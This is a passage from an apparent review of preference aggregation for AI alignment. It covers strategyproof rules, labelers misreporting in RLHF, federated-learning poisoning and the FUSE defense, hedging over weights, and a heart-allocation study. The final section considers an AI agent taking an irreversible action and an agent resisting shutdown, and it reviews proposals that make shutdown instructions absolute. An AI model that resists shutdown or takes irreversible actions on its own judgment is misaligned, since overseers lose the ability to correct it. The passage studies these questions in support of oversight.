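No group can benefit from moving the median. Group 1 could move it only by reporting an ideal above 0.3, and group 3 only by reporting one below 0.3, and either move would take the setting further from that group's true ideal. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply because people's preferences on the line are restricted, so somebody whose ideal is 0.2 can't prefer 0.9 to 0.3.

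The median minimizes the sum of the distances, while the average minimizes the sum of their squares. So whether an ordinary weighted sum of losses is strategyproof depends on how the developer measures loss.

With the midpoint rule, group 3 also has a reason to exaggerate. If it reports 1 while group 1 reports 0, the setting is 0.5, and neither group can push it any further. The setting would be the same if group 1's true ideal were 0.4, so the developer learns very little from the reports.

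*Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) describes a theorem by Hervé Moulin about strategyproof rules on a line. Any such rule that treats people alike and always picks a Pareto-optimal point takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed points. With three groups and both fixed points at 0.5, the median of the five numbers is 0.5. The midpoint rule reached the same point after both groups exaggerated, but under the median rule no group has to misreport.

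Strategyproof rules can still do badly by the worst-off group. At the median of 0.3, group 3 has a loss of 0.6, about 1.7 times the lowest achievable worst-group loss. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026) recounts Procaccia and Tennenholtz's general result that the best guarantee a strategyproof rule can give is a worst-group loss of at most 2 times the minimum, or 1.5 times if it can randomize.

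The rule that achieves 1.5 picks the lowest report a quarter of the time, the highest a quarter of the time, and the midpoint half the time. If group 1 reports 0, the midpoint moves 0.1 closer to group 1's ideal, but the lowest report moves 0.2 further away. The rule picks the midpoint twice as often as the lowest report, so the two effects cancel and group 1's expected loss stays at 0.35.

### A hundred groups

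With more groups, a single extreme report has much less effect on an average but just as much effect on the worst case. Suppose there are 100 groups, with one ideal at 0.2, one at 0.9 and the other 98 at 0.3. The table uses the power rule from the section on tempered objectives, which raises each group's loss to the power q + 1 and minimizes the sum.

| q | Honest reports | One group moves from 0.2 to 0 | Movement | Price of strategyproofness |
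|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (average) | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.002 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
| No limit (worst case) | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 2 |

The exaggeration of 0.2 moves the average by 1 percent of that amount, the worst-case solution by 50 percent, and the tempered setting at q = 5 by about 15 percent, so tempering reduces the incentive to lie without removing it. Any one of the 98 groups at 0.3 could also lower the worst-case setting to 0.45 by reporting 0, and all 98 would gain.

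The last column comes from a theorem by Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*. They score a setting by the (q + 1)th root of the summed powers, and prove that the median is within a factor of 2^(q/(q+1)) of the best score. No strategyproof rule that avoids chance can guarantee a lower factor. The factor rises with q, so as an objective gets closer to the worst case, a developer may have to give up more to make honest reporting the best strategy.

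### False regrets and blocked rankings

Regret removes one way of cheating because it subtracts any extra loss that a group claims equally at every setting. Under worst-case loss, group 1 in the three-group example could report its ideal honestly but claim an extra loss of 0.2 at every setting, which would also move the result to 0.45.

However, regret also depends on how well each group could have done, and a group can lie about that. The table adapts Agarwal and Zhang's example of an option nobody chooses. Models X and Y serve group 1 equally well, but group 1 reports a loss of zero under X.

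| Model | Group 1, true loss | Group 1, reported loss | Group 2, loss | Worst regret, honest | Worst regret after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The lie changes the choice from Z to Y, which lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 and raises group 2's by 0.50. Group 1 tells the truth about Y and Z, so checking its claims about the serious candidates wouldn't expose the lie. Minimizing worst-case loss would select Z with or without the lie. A developer who uses regret should therefore measure each group's best result instead of asking the group to report it.

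Under Sen's intersection rule, one extreme report can block a ranking. In the language experiment, the pooled model ranks above the robust one for every document weight from 0.1 to 0.5, but the two tie at 0.66 and the order reverses above that. If the admissible set includes every weighting that at least one stakeholder accepts, a single person who claims to accept a weight of 0.7 leaves the two models unranked, no matter how many other people take part.

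A false report that adds weightings can't reverse a ranking, but it can block one. Blocking helps only people who like what the developer does when there is no ranking. If the developer keeps the current model in that case, the model's supporters have a reason to overstate their doubts. The developer could admit only weightings that at least 5 percent of stakeholders accept, but that would also exclude sincere views held by fewer people.

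### Strategic labelers in preference training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same standard to the people who compare a model's replies. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise their own expected reward by answering as if they had a different reward function. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, nor a method by Zhong and colleagues that maximizes total reward is strategyproof.

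Their example against MaxMin-RLHF has two labelers and two replies. Labeler 1's true values for replies A and B are 0.5 and 0.75, and labeler 2's are 0.5 and 0.375. The method picks A because the lower of the two rewards is 0.5 under A and 0.375 under B. If labeler 1 answers as if A were worth 0, the lower reward under A falls to 0 and the method picks B. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.125. The lie defeats the method's purpose of protecting the worse-off labeler, although it raises the total reward.

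One labeler can do far more damage to a method that adds up rewards. Suppose reply A is worth just under 1 to each of 99 labelers and nothing to the hundredth, who slightly prefers reply B. Reply B also rhymes, but none of the labelers value rhyme. If the hundredth labeler falsely claims to value rhyme at 99, the method picks B, which provides almost none of the achievable welfare.

That example is a worst case. It requires a method that accepts claims 99 times as strong as the honest labelers' preferences, and the proof assumes unlimited comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, somebody who prefers a reply by 10 units chooses it 99.995 percent of the time, so it would take an enormous number of answers to establish a strength of 99. A developer could also cap the strengths, but this would understate the preferences of anybody who really does care that much.

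Making a method fully strategyproof can also reduce the total value of the replies it chooses. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite reply, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth 0.99. They value every other reply at 0. The second choice has a total value of 9.9, and each favorite has a total of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an extension of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to show that a strategyproof method can only follow individual labelers, choose between two replies fixed in advance, or mix such rules at random. None of these reliably chooses the shared second choice. With k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total.

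To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each reward function is a weighted sum of known features and that a policy can set every feature independently. Their method estimates each labeler's feature weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, a labeler's gain from lying is at most roughly proportional to √(d/n). If the k labelers are a random sample, the shortfall from the best total reward is roughly proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n). If the number of labelers doubles, each must therefore make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

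The independence assumption is strong for language models, since a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. It also turns the method into something close to a majority vote on each feature, because only the sign of the median determines which way to push that feature. A minority that cares intensely about a feature can't outweigh a majority with a mild preference. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring intensity, which is the information a developer would need to help people who are badly served.

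### Letting one person decide

Another way to encourage honest reports is a random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and does what that person reports wanting. A report matters only if the person who made it is drawn, and in that case a truthful report gets them what they want. When losses are distances, *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) shows that the expected total distance is at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum for n people. In the three-group example, it is 0.933, against 0.7 at the median, a ratio of 4/3, which is exactly the limit for n = 3.

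Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study random dictatorship for AI models. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and measure welfare as the gain over choosing between two replies at random. A single model whose replies vary at random can give each person the same expected welfare as a lottery would, or come as close as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to hold a lottery.

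Random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee in this setting. If 99 people prefer reply A by 1 unit and one person prefers B by 200, B is better by 101 units in total, but random dictatorship picks A 99 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such extreme pattern in real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. On these four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. But some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot replies did worse than they would have under a coin toss.

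Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled preference training becomes strategyproof when labelers answer without noise and the training questions match those the model will face. This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, which involve methods that estimate how strongly each labeler feels. A noise-free answer reveals only which of two replies a labeler prefers, so the labeler can't exaggerate the strength of that preference. Real answers are noisy, so a labeler who would honestly choose a reply 60 percent of the time can exaggerate by choosing it every time.

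The proof also assumes that the model picks each of two replies about as often as the labelers did. A system that always gives the reply with the highest reward is easier to manipulate, because pooled training follows the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier example, 55 percent of people prefer reply A to B, but B wins because everybody ranks C, a clumsy copy of B, just below B. If more than 35 percent of all people are A supporters who falsely rank C above B, B's average win rate against the other two replies falls below A's 55 percent, and A wins.

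### Charging for influence

Payments can make it worthwhile for groups to report honestly while the provider still picks the model with the highest total value. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers hospitals or company departments that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. Suppose group 1 values model P at 5 and Q at nothing, while two other groups value Q at 3 and 1 and P at nothing. The provider picks P and charges group 1 the 4 units that the others lose. If P were worth only 3 to group 1, it could still get P by claiming 5, but it would pay 1 more than P is worth to it.

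Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B, with one group that wanted harmless replies and another that wanted funny ones. They also ran a second test on summaries. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. When payments were added, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tried. To keep the computation manageable, they chose among ready-made blends of two trained models. Calculating exact payments would require an extra training run for each group.

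This payment rule doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF or Nash welfare, because it requires the objective to be a sum of the groups' rewards. It also suits hospitals with budgets better than members of the public, since it charges people for disagreeing with the majority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an alternative for paid labelers, who are paid according to how their answers relate to other people's. Such schemes can reward honesty even when nobody can check whether an answer is true.

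### High losses that aren't real

In federated learning, a client can mislead the server with false data or false model updates. Objectives that favor badly served clients make this worse. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *FedPCA* that wrong labels can make a fair training method do worse than ordinary federated averaging. Clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have high losses, so raising the weight of high-loss clients amplifies the label errors, while lowering it neglects the rare data.

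Wu and colleagues separate the two by comparing each client's loss with how clearly the model's internal features cluster that client's data, which they can measure without labels. If the clusters are clear but the loss is high, the labels are probably wrong. Regret also offers partial protection, because a client with random labels, like the coin-toss client, has little regret. Consistently wrong labels are more dangerous, because a specialist can learn them, which makes the client look neglected.

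Deliberate attacks are harder to detect. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies q-fair training where the server receives only each client's update, already scaled up by that client's loss. Size alone therefore can't distinguish an honest client with a high loss from an attacker. FUSE uses 20 trusted examples of each class to work out what honest updates could look like. It first rejects updates that are far too large, then those that fit no plausible mix of classes.

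In tests of FUSE, 4 attackers joined 10 honest clients in each round. On a standard image dataset, FUSE kept accuracy at 73.9 percent under the most damaging of seven attacks, compared with 43.8 percent for the best competing method. Across all four datasets, it rejected at most 9.7 percent of the updates from honest clients with high losses. The theory behind FUSE assumes that honest clients differ only in how common each class is, so FUSE may mistake an honest client with unusual examples for an attacker. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) also acknowledges that corrupted data are hard to distinguish from data that are merely different.

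### Evidence from practice

Nobody appears to have documented labelers misreporting their preferences to steer a released language model. The evidence so far consists of proofs, simulations and attacks that researchers designed. Paid labelers may have little reason to lie, since they seldom know how a developer will combine their answers and each has only a small influence on an average. Both would change if a developer announced a worst-group objective and invited organized stakeholders to report their own losses.

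Coordinated users are a more plausible threat than a lone labeler. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) study groups of users who change the data they share to influence a classifier, and derive bounds on how much these groups can achieve. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) warns that a group may sway an algorithm that no single user could, and that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

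Strategyproofness also assumes that the developer knows who is reporting. If group 3 in the line example registers two fake groups with the same ideal, the reports become 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the median moves from 0.3 to 0.9. The midpoint stays at 0.55 because it depends only on the lowest and highest reports.

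## Hedging over weights or declining to rank

When people disagree about how much each group should count, a developer can hedge over the admissible weightings or rank two options only when all those weightings agree on their order. Hedging never reverses a ranking that every admissible weighting supports, and the two approaches differ only where the weightings disagree.

### Why hedging respects agreement

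Suppose option a is at least as good as option b under every admissible weighting, so its weighted loss is never higher. Let λ* be the weighting under which a does worst. Then

a's worst loss = a's loss under λ* ≤ b's loss under λ* ≤ b's worst loss.

Under any given weighting, b's loss is at least as high as a's, and it can't exceed b's maximum loss. An option's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any option achieves under the same weighting. This subtracts the same amount from both losses, so a's regret is never higher than b's under the same weighting, and the same argument applies.

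If a is strictly better under every admissible weighting, its worst case is strictly better too. If a is better under only some weightings and equal under the rest, the worst cases can tie, as they did for the improved and equalized models in the lung cancer example. A developer can break such ties with the intersection quasi-ordering.

Apart from ties, hedging keeps every ranking that the intersection approach gives and adds rankings only where the weightings disagree. The table shows whether the pooled or the robust language model ranks higher for three ranges of the weight on documents.

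| Document weight | Under every weighting | By worst-case loss | By worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Pooled | Pooled | Pooled |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Unranked | Robust | Robust |
| 0 to 1 | Unranked | Robust | Pooled |

Over the full range, the two ways of hedging give opposite answers, so the admissible weights can't be the whole reason for either answer.

Many other rules also respect agreement. A developer could judge each model by its best result over the set of admissible weightings, or by one weighting picked at random from that set. The proof therefore shows that hedging is compatible with what people agree on, but it gives no reason to prefer caution to optimism.

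### A theorem that joins the two rankings

Economists have studied the same relationship for beliefs. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, consider a person who doesn't know how likely different states of the world are and has two rankings. The incomplete ranking contains preferences the person can convince others are right, and the complete ranking contains preferences that others can't convince the person are wrong.

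Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires the complete ranking to include every comparison in the incomplete one. Caution requires the person to treat an option with a certain result as at least as good as an uncertain one, unless they can show that the uncertain option is at least as good.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that, under some standard conditions on each ranking, both axioms hold exactly when the same set of probabilities and the same utility function generate both rankings. In the incomplete ranking, an option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. This unanimity rule comes from Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*. The complete ranking orders options by their lowest expected utility over the same set.

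The axioms imply that an option is worth its lowest expected utility. Suppose an uncertain option has an expected utility between 3 and 8, depending on which probabilities are used. It beats a certain 2.9 whichever probabilities are used, so by Consistency it is worth at least 2.9. It doesn't beat a certain 3.1 under every set of probabilities, so by Caution it is worth at most 3.1. The same reasoning works for numbers as close to 3 as you like, so the option is worth exactly 3.

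The algebra still works if you replace states of the world with groups and probabilities with weights. An option that gives every group the same loss corresponds to a guaranteed result, because its weighted loss is the same under every weighting. A cautious rule then favors equal losses unless the alternative is at least as good under every admissible weighting.

Hedging over the weights makes sense when they stand for an unknown mix of future users, since a model with equal losses performs equally well for any mix, but it is harder to defend when they stand for moral claims. Hedging between possible states of the world, only one of which turns out to be real, protects one person from bad luck, but the groups all exist at once, so hedging between them can make some people worse off to help others. The theorem also relies on one person's utility function. For groups, the counterpart is a common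 scale of loss, which people's choices between replies can't provide.

The theorem doesn't support minimizing worst-case regret, because doing so violates Caution. In the example with two clients, one of which has coin-toss answers, agnostic training gives both a loss of 0.693. Minimizing worst-case regret gives the coin-toss client a loss of 0.916 and the other client 0.223. This unequal result is worse for the coin-toss client, so it isn't at least as good as the equal result under every weighting, and Caution favors the equal result.

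Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as a much more demanding assumption than Consistency, and acknowledge that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable. Without Caution, the complete ranking can use a smaller set of probabilities, or just one. The same is true of weights. If people consider any document weight from 0.5 to 0.9 admissible, hedging over the whole range selects the robust model. Hedging only over weights from 0.5 to 0.6 selects the pooled model, without contradicting any ranking that holds at every weight in the full range.

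### The case for hedging

The argument for hedging begins with the need to choose a model to release. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, "decisions eventually have to be made", and an incomplete ranking may not be enough to make them. One objection is that a developer could release nothing, but that also has consequences for every group, so it is another option to rank. A better objection is that the developer doesn't need a complete ranking to choose, because they can pick any option that no other option beats.

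Some philosophers reply that picking in this way leaves a person open to exploitation. Suppose a developer can't rank the pooled model against the robust one, or against a slightly worse copy of the robust one. The developer might swap the robust model for the pooled one, then the pooled one for the copy, and end up worse off than at the start. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Thornley and Petersen, which is never to accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. With that rule, the developer refuses the copy. So the need to choose is a reason to have some way of choosing, but it doesn't show that this must be a complete ranking.

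Minimizing the worst-group loss guarantees a ceiling on every group's loss, which the intersection approach does not. If the intersection approach is applied over the full set of weightings, a developer who picked freely among unbeaten models could release the document-only one, which does very badly on conversations.

Guarantees can require large sacrifices, though, as they did in the census experiment. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) point out in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the lowest result often leads to inefficient solutions overall.

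Narrowing the admissible set reduces that downside but weakens the guarantee, which then covers only mixes of groups, not each group separately. With document weights from 0.1 to 0.3, the pooled model's weighted log loss is at most 4.267. On its own, that ceiling would allow a log loss of up to 14.2 on documents, even though giving all 10,000 words equal probability would result in a loss of only 9.2. A developer who wants a guarantee for each group should cap each group's loss directly.

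The argument also depends on caution being a reasonable response to ignorance. Caution is often reasonable when the future mix of users is unknown and a bad result would be severe. But ignorance alone doesn't make the worst case more likely than any other, and cautious people can disagree about whether to limit losses or regrets.

If the disagreement is moral, there may be no unknown fact to be cautious about. A defender of hedging could instead argue that whoever stands to lose most has the strongest complaint. This argument, much like Rawls's, supports giving priority to the worst-off, and it would apply even if everybody knew the weights.

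### The case for declining to rank

People who prefer to leave some options unranked often argue that the weights have no correct value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better overall. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

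Assuming that people can compare any two options may make AI systems less safe. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from their choices. A person who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes the person look irrational to the assistant. An assistant that is sure what a person wants and models them as irrational has less reason to let them overrule it. Standard preference training creates this problem because labelers must always pick a reply, even when they can't compare the options.

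The main theoretical reply comes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people share the same beliefs and that they and the AI system all follow expected utility theory. If the system also prefers whatever everybody prefers, it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. But expected utility theory requires complete preferences, so anybody who thinks some options are incomparable can reject that assumption. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, and Harsanyi needed a separate argument to make them equal.

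Another reason to decline is that a worst-case rule adds its own ethical judgment. The 2010 theorem makes this precise, because the extra verdicts come from Caution rather than from anything people agree on. Słowik and Bottou showed that hedging is an indirect way of choosing weights, and the people affected may not realize that anyone has chosen them.

But a developer that declines to rank the models still needs a rule for choosing one, and that rule can favor somebody too. Bewley's theory assumes inertia, meaning that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. With the full set of weightings, none of the four language models outranks another, so the developer would keep whichever it released first, even if that was the document-only model. People whom the first model serves badly would lose every time because of the order of release.

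The published version of Bewley's paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), largely defends inertia as rational. For a developer, the most obvious reason for inertia is that changing a model disrupts people who rely on it. The developer can count that disruption as part of the new model's loss, without a separate rule favoring the old one. When the ranking gives no answer, the developer can also hold a vote, draw lots or ask a representative panel instead of keeping the old model by default.

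This leads to the argument that the people affected should make the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards negotiated by stakeholders, with different standards for different uses, instead of maximizing everyone's combined preferences. They object that most labelers may fail to notice discrimination against a minority, so simple pooling can produce a harmful system. They also consider it computationally infeasible to optimize all of humanity's preferences, and warn that trying to do so with one system would concentrate power among its creators.

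Stakeholders may never agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a developer could use norms people would hypothetically accept, and that people can run separate systems when their choices barely affect others. They also expect norms to be easier to agree on than a way of comparing everybody's preferences. Relying on hypothetical acceptance gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would accept. Separate systems are a better answer, but they don't help when one group's system harms another, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize.

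Conitzer and colleagues defend combining preferences, as long as developers choose the method openly and use research on voting. They suggest ways to keep participation manageable, such as citizens' assemblies, elected representatives or letting people delegate their say. Their account of Arrow's theorem also suggests a drawback to leaving options unranked. Arrow required a complete ranking, and dropping that requirement is one way to avoid the dictator in his theorem. Ranking options only when everybody agrees avoids a dictator, but it gives every person the kind of veto described in the last section.

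### One default for everyone

If a developer has to choose one default model for everyone, neither approach is enough alone. The developer can sensibly start by removing any model that another beats under every admissible weighting, then hedge among the rest. Hedging would rarely have selected a removed model anyway, but removing those models first shows how much of the decision depends on the hedge. For document weights from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, this step removes the two specialists, so the developer needs the hedge only to choose between the pooled and robust models.

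Averaging people's weights is another way to reach a single policy. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, applied it to donor heart allocation in the United States. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of an allocation system, rather than to say which of two patients should get a heart. Participants answered an average of about 40 questions, and an algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave to six objectives.

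The researchers averaged these weights and trained a policy to maximize the resulting score. They tested it in a simulation based on historical data from April to December 2019. The table compares it with current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life.

| Objective | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | Most years gained | Trained policy |
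|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, socioeconomically disadvantaged | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
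| Miles traveled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The trained policy achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current policy and 92 percent for the simple rule. All three percentages use the averaged weights, so they measure how well each policy does by those weights, not whether averaging was the right way to combine people's views.

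The choice between the trained policy and the current one probably doesn't depend on averaging. The trained policy is better on five objectives and worse only on distance, which most participants gave little weight. The intersection approach would probably rank the trained policy higher after ruling out weightings that heavily favor distance.

The trained policy and the simple rule are much closer. The simple rule gains slightly more years of life and gives slightly more patients a transplant within a year, while the trained policy does better for both disadvantaged groups. Participants' weights varied widely, so some of them may prefer the simple rule. Applying each person's weights to both policies would show which one each person prefers. Averaging the weights makes a difference only if participants rank the policies differently. In that case the average favors the trained policy, and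 a hedge over the 26 sets of weights might give a different result.

Averaging also requires a common scale. Zilberstein and colleagues scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to one. Somebody who cares equally about all six objectives has a total weight of √6, or about 2.4, while somebody who cares about only one has a total of 1. Making the weights themselves add up to one would remove this difference. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that option and note that fairness-aware or strategyproof rules could replace the average.

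The study assumes that any two outcomes can be compared. Participants could answer "too close to call", but the algorithm treats this answer as a sign that the two outcomes are about equally good. Somebody who can't compare extra years of life with fairer access to transplants would give the same answer as somebody who finds them equally valuable. The estimated weights correctly predicted 75.8 percent of answers to ten further questions per person, or 80.0 percent after leaving out the "too close to call" answers. The errors could come from carelessness, outcomes that participants couldn't compare, or preferences that don't fit a weighted sum.

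### A menu or adjustable behavior

When people can use different models, there is less need for a single ranking. If the developer offers both specialist models, leaving them unranked works better than hedging, because each group can choose the one that suits it.

Menus can also protect the worst-served objective. Siddique and colleagues train a set of policies and let users select one with their own preference weights. Each policy maximizes a generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the objectives' rewards from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. The weights apply to positions in this order rather than to particular objectives, so the user controls how much priority the lowest reward gets. This is equivalent to hedging over every way of assigning the same weights to the objectives. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards of 2 and 5, the function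 gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, which is lower than the 4.1 from the opposite assignment.

A single reply can also offer several options. Conitzer and colleagues suggest answering some questions with a short list of responses that together represent what different people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant should help someone facing a hard personal choice make an informed decision, without pretending to know which option is better.

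Somebody still has to choose the default settings, and hedging is a reasonable way to do that. A menu also works poorly when a user's choice affects other people. Letting each user decide how readily an assistant helps with harassment would give the people being harassed no say. Such settings need limits that apply to everyone.

### An action nobody can undo

Suppose an AI system that manages a region's water could flood a valley to build a reservoir. The nearby city would benefit, and the valley's residents would lose their homes. People accept any weight on the city from 0.4 to 0.7. The loss figures are invented. The city loses 1 unit if the decision waits a year. The third option assumes that public consultation during that year settles the weight.

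| Option | City's loss | Valley's loss | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 9 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Never build | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Consult for a year, then decide | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision | 5.5 | 0.7 |

If the only options are to build now or never, both kinds of hedge lead to building. But building is the worse choice for anyone who gives the city less than half the weight, and nobody can undo it if that view turns out to be right. If waiting is also an option, both hedges lead to waiting. The decision after the consultation can follow whatever weight people have settled on, so waiting has the lowest worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case regret. Because that later decision depends on the weight, the loss from waiting is highest at a weight of 0.5, inside the admissible range, and checking only the ends of the range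 would miss this maximum.

Hedging therefore handles irreversible actions badly if the developer leaves out the option to learn more. But if the consultation wouldn't settle anything, building after a year has a worst-case loss of 6.2, compared with 5.8 for building now. Waiting is valuable when people can find out the correct weight or reach an agreement, but much less so when there is no correct weight and no prospect of agreement.

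Declining to rank doesn't protect the valley by itself either. If building and not building are unranked, an AI agent that may pick any unbeaten option is free to build. It needs another rule, such as leaving irreversible decisions to people when admissible weightings disagree. Bewley's inertia would also stop it, and the case for inertia is much stronger here than for an ordinary software update, which a developer can reverse. But the effects of inaction can be irreversible too. Patients on a transplant waiting list may die while officials debate the weights, so any delay needs a deadline and someone with authority to decide.

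Leaving such decisions to people works only if the agent lets them stop it. Benavoli and colleagues propose that a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no gain on a task could justify ignoring it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss an approach, based on work by Thornley, that gives the agent incomplete preferences. The agent ranks outcomes within a given sequence of instructions but has no preference between different sequences. It then has no reliable tendency to resist a shutdown or to steer its user toward instructions that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.
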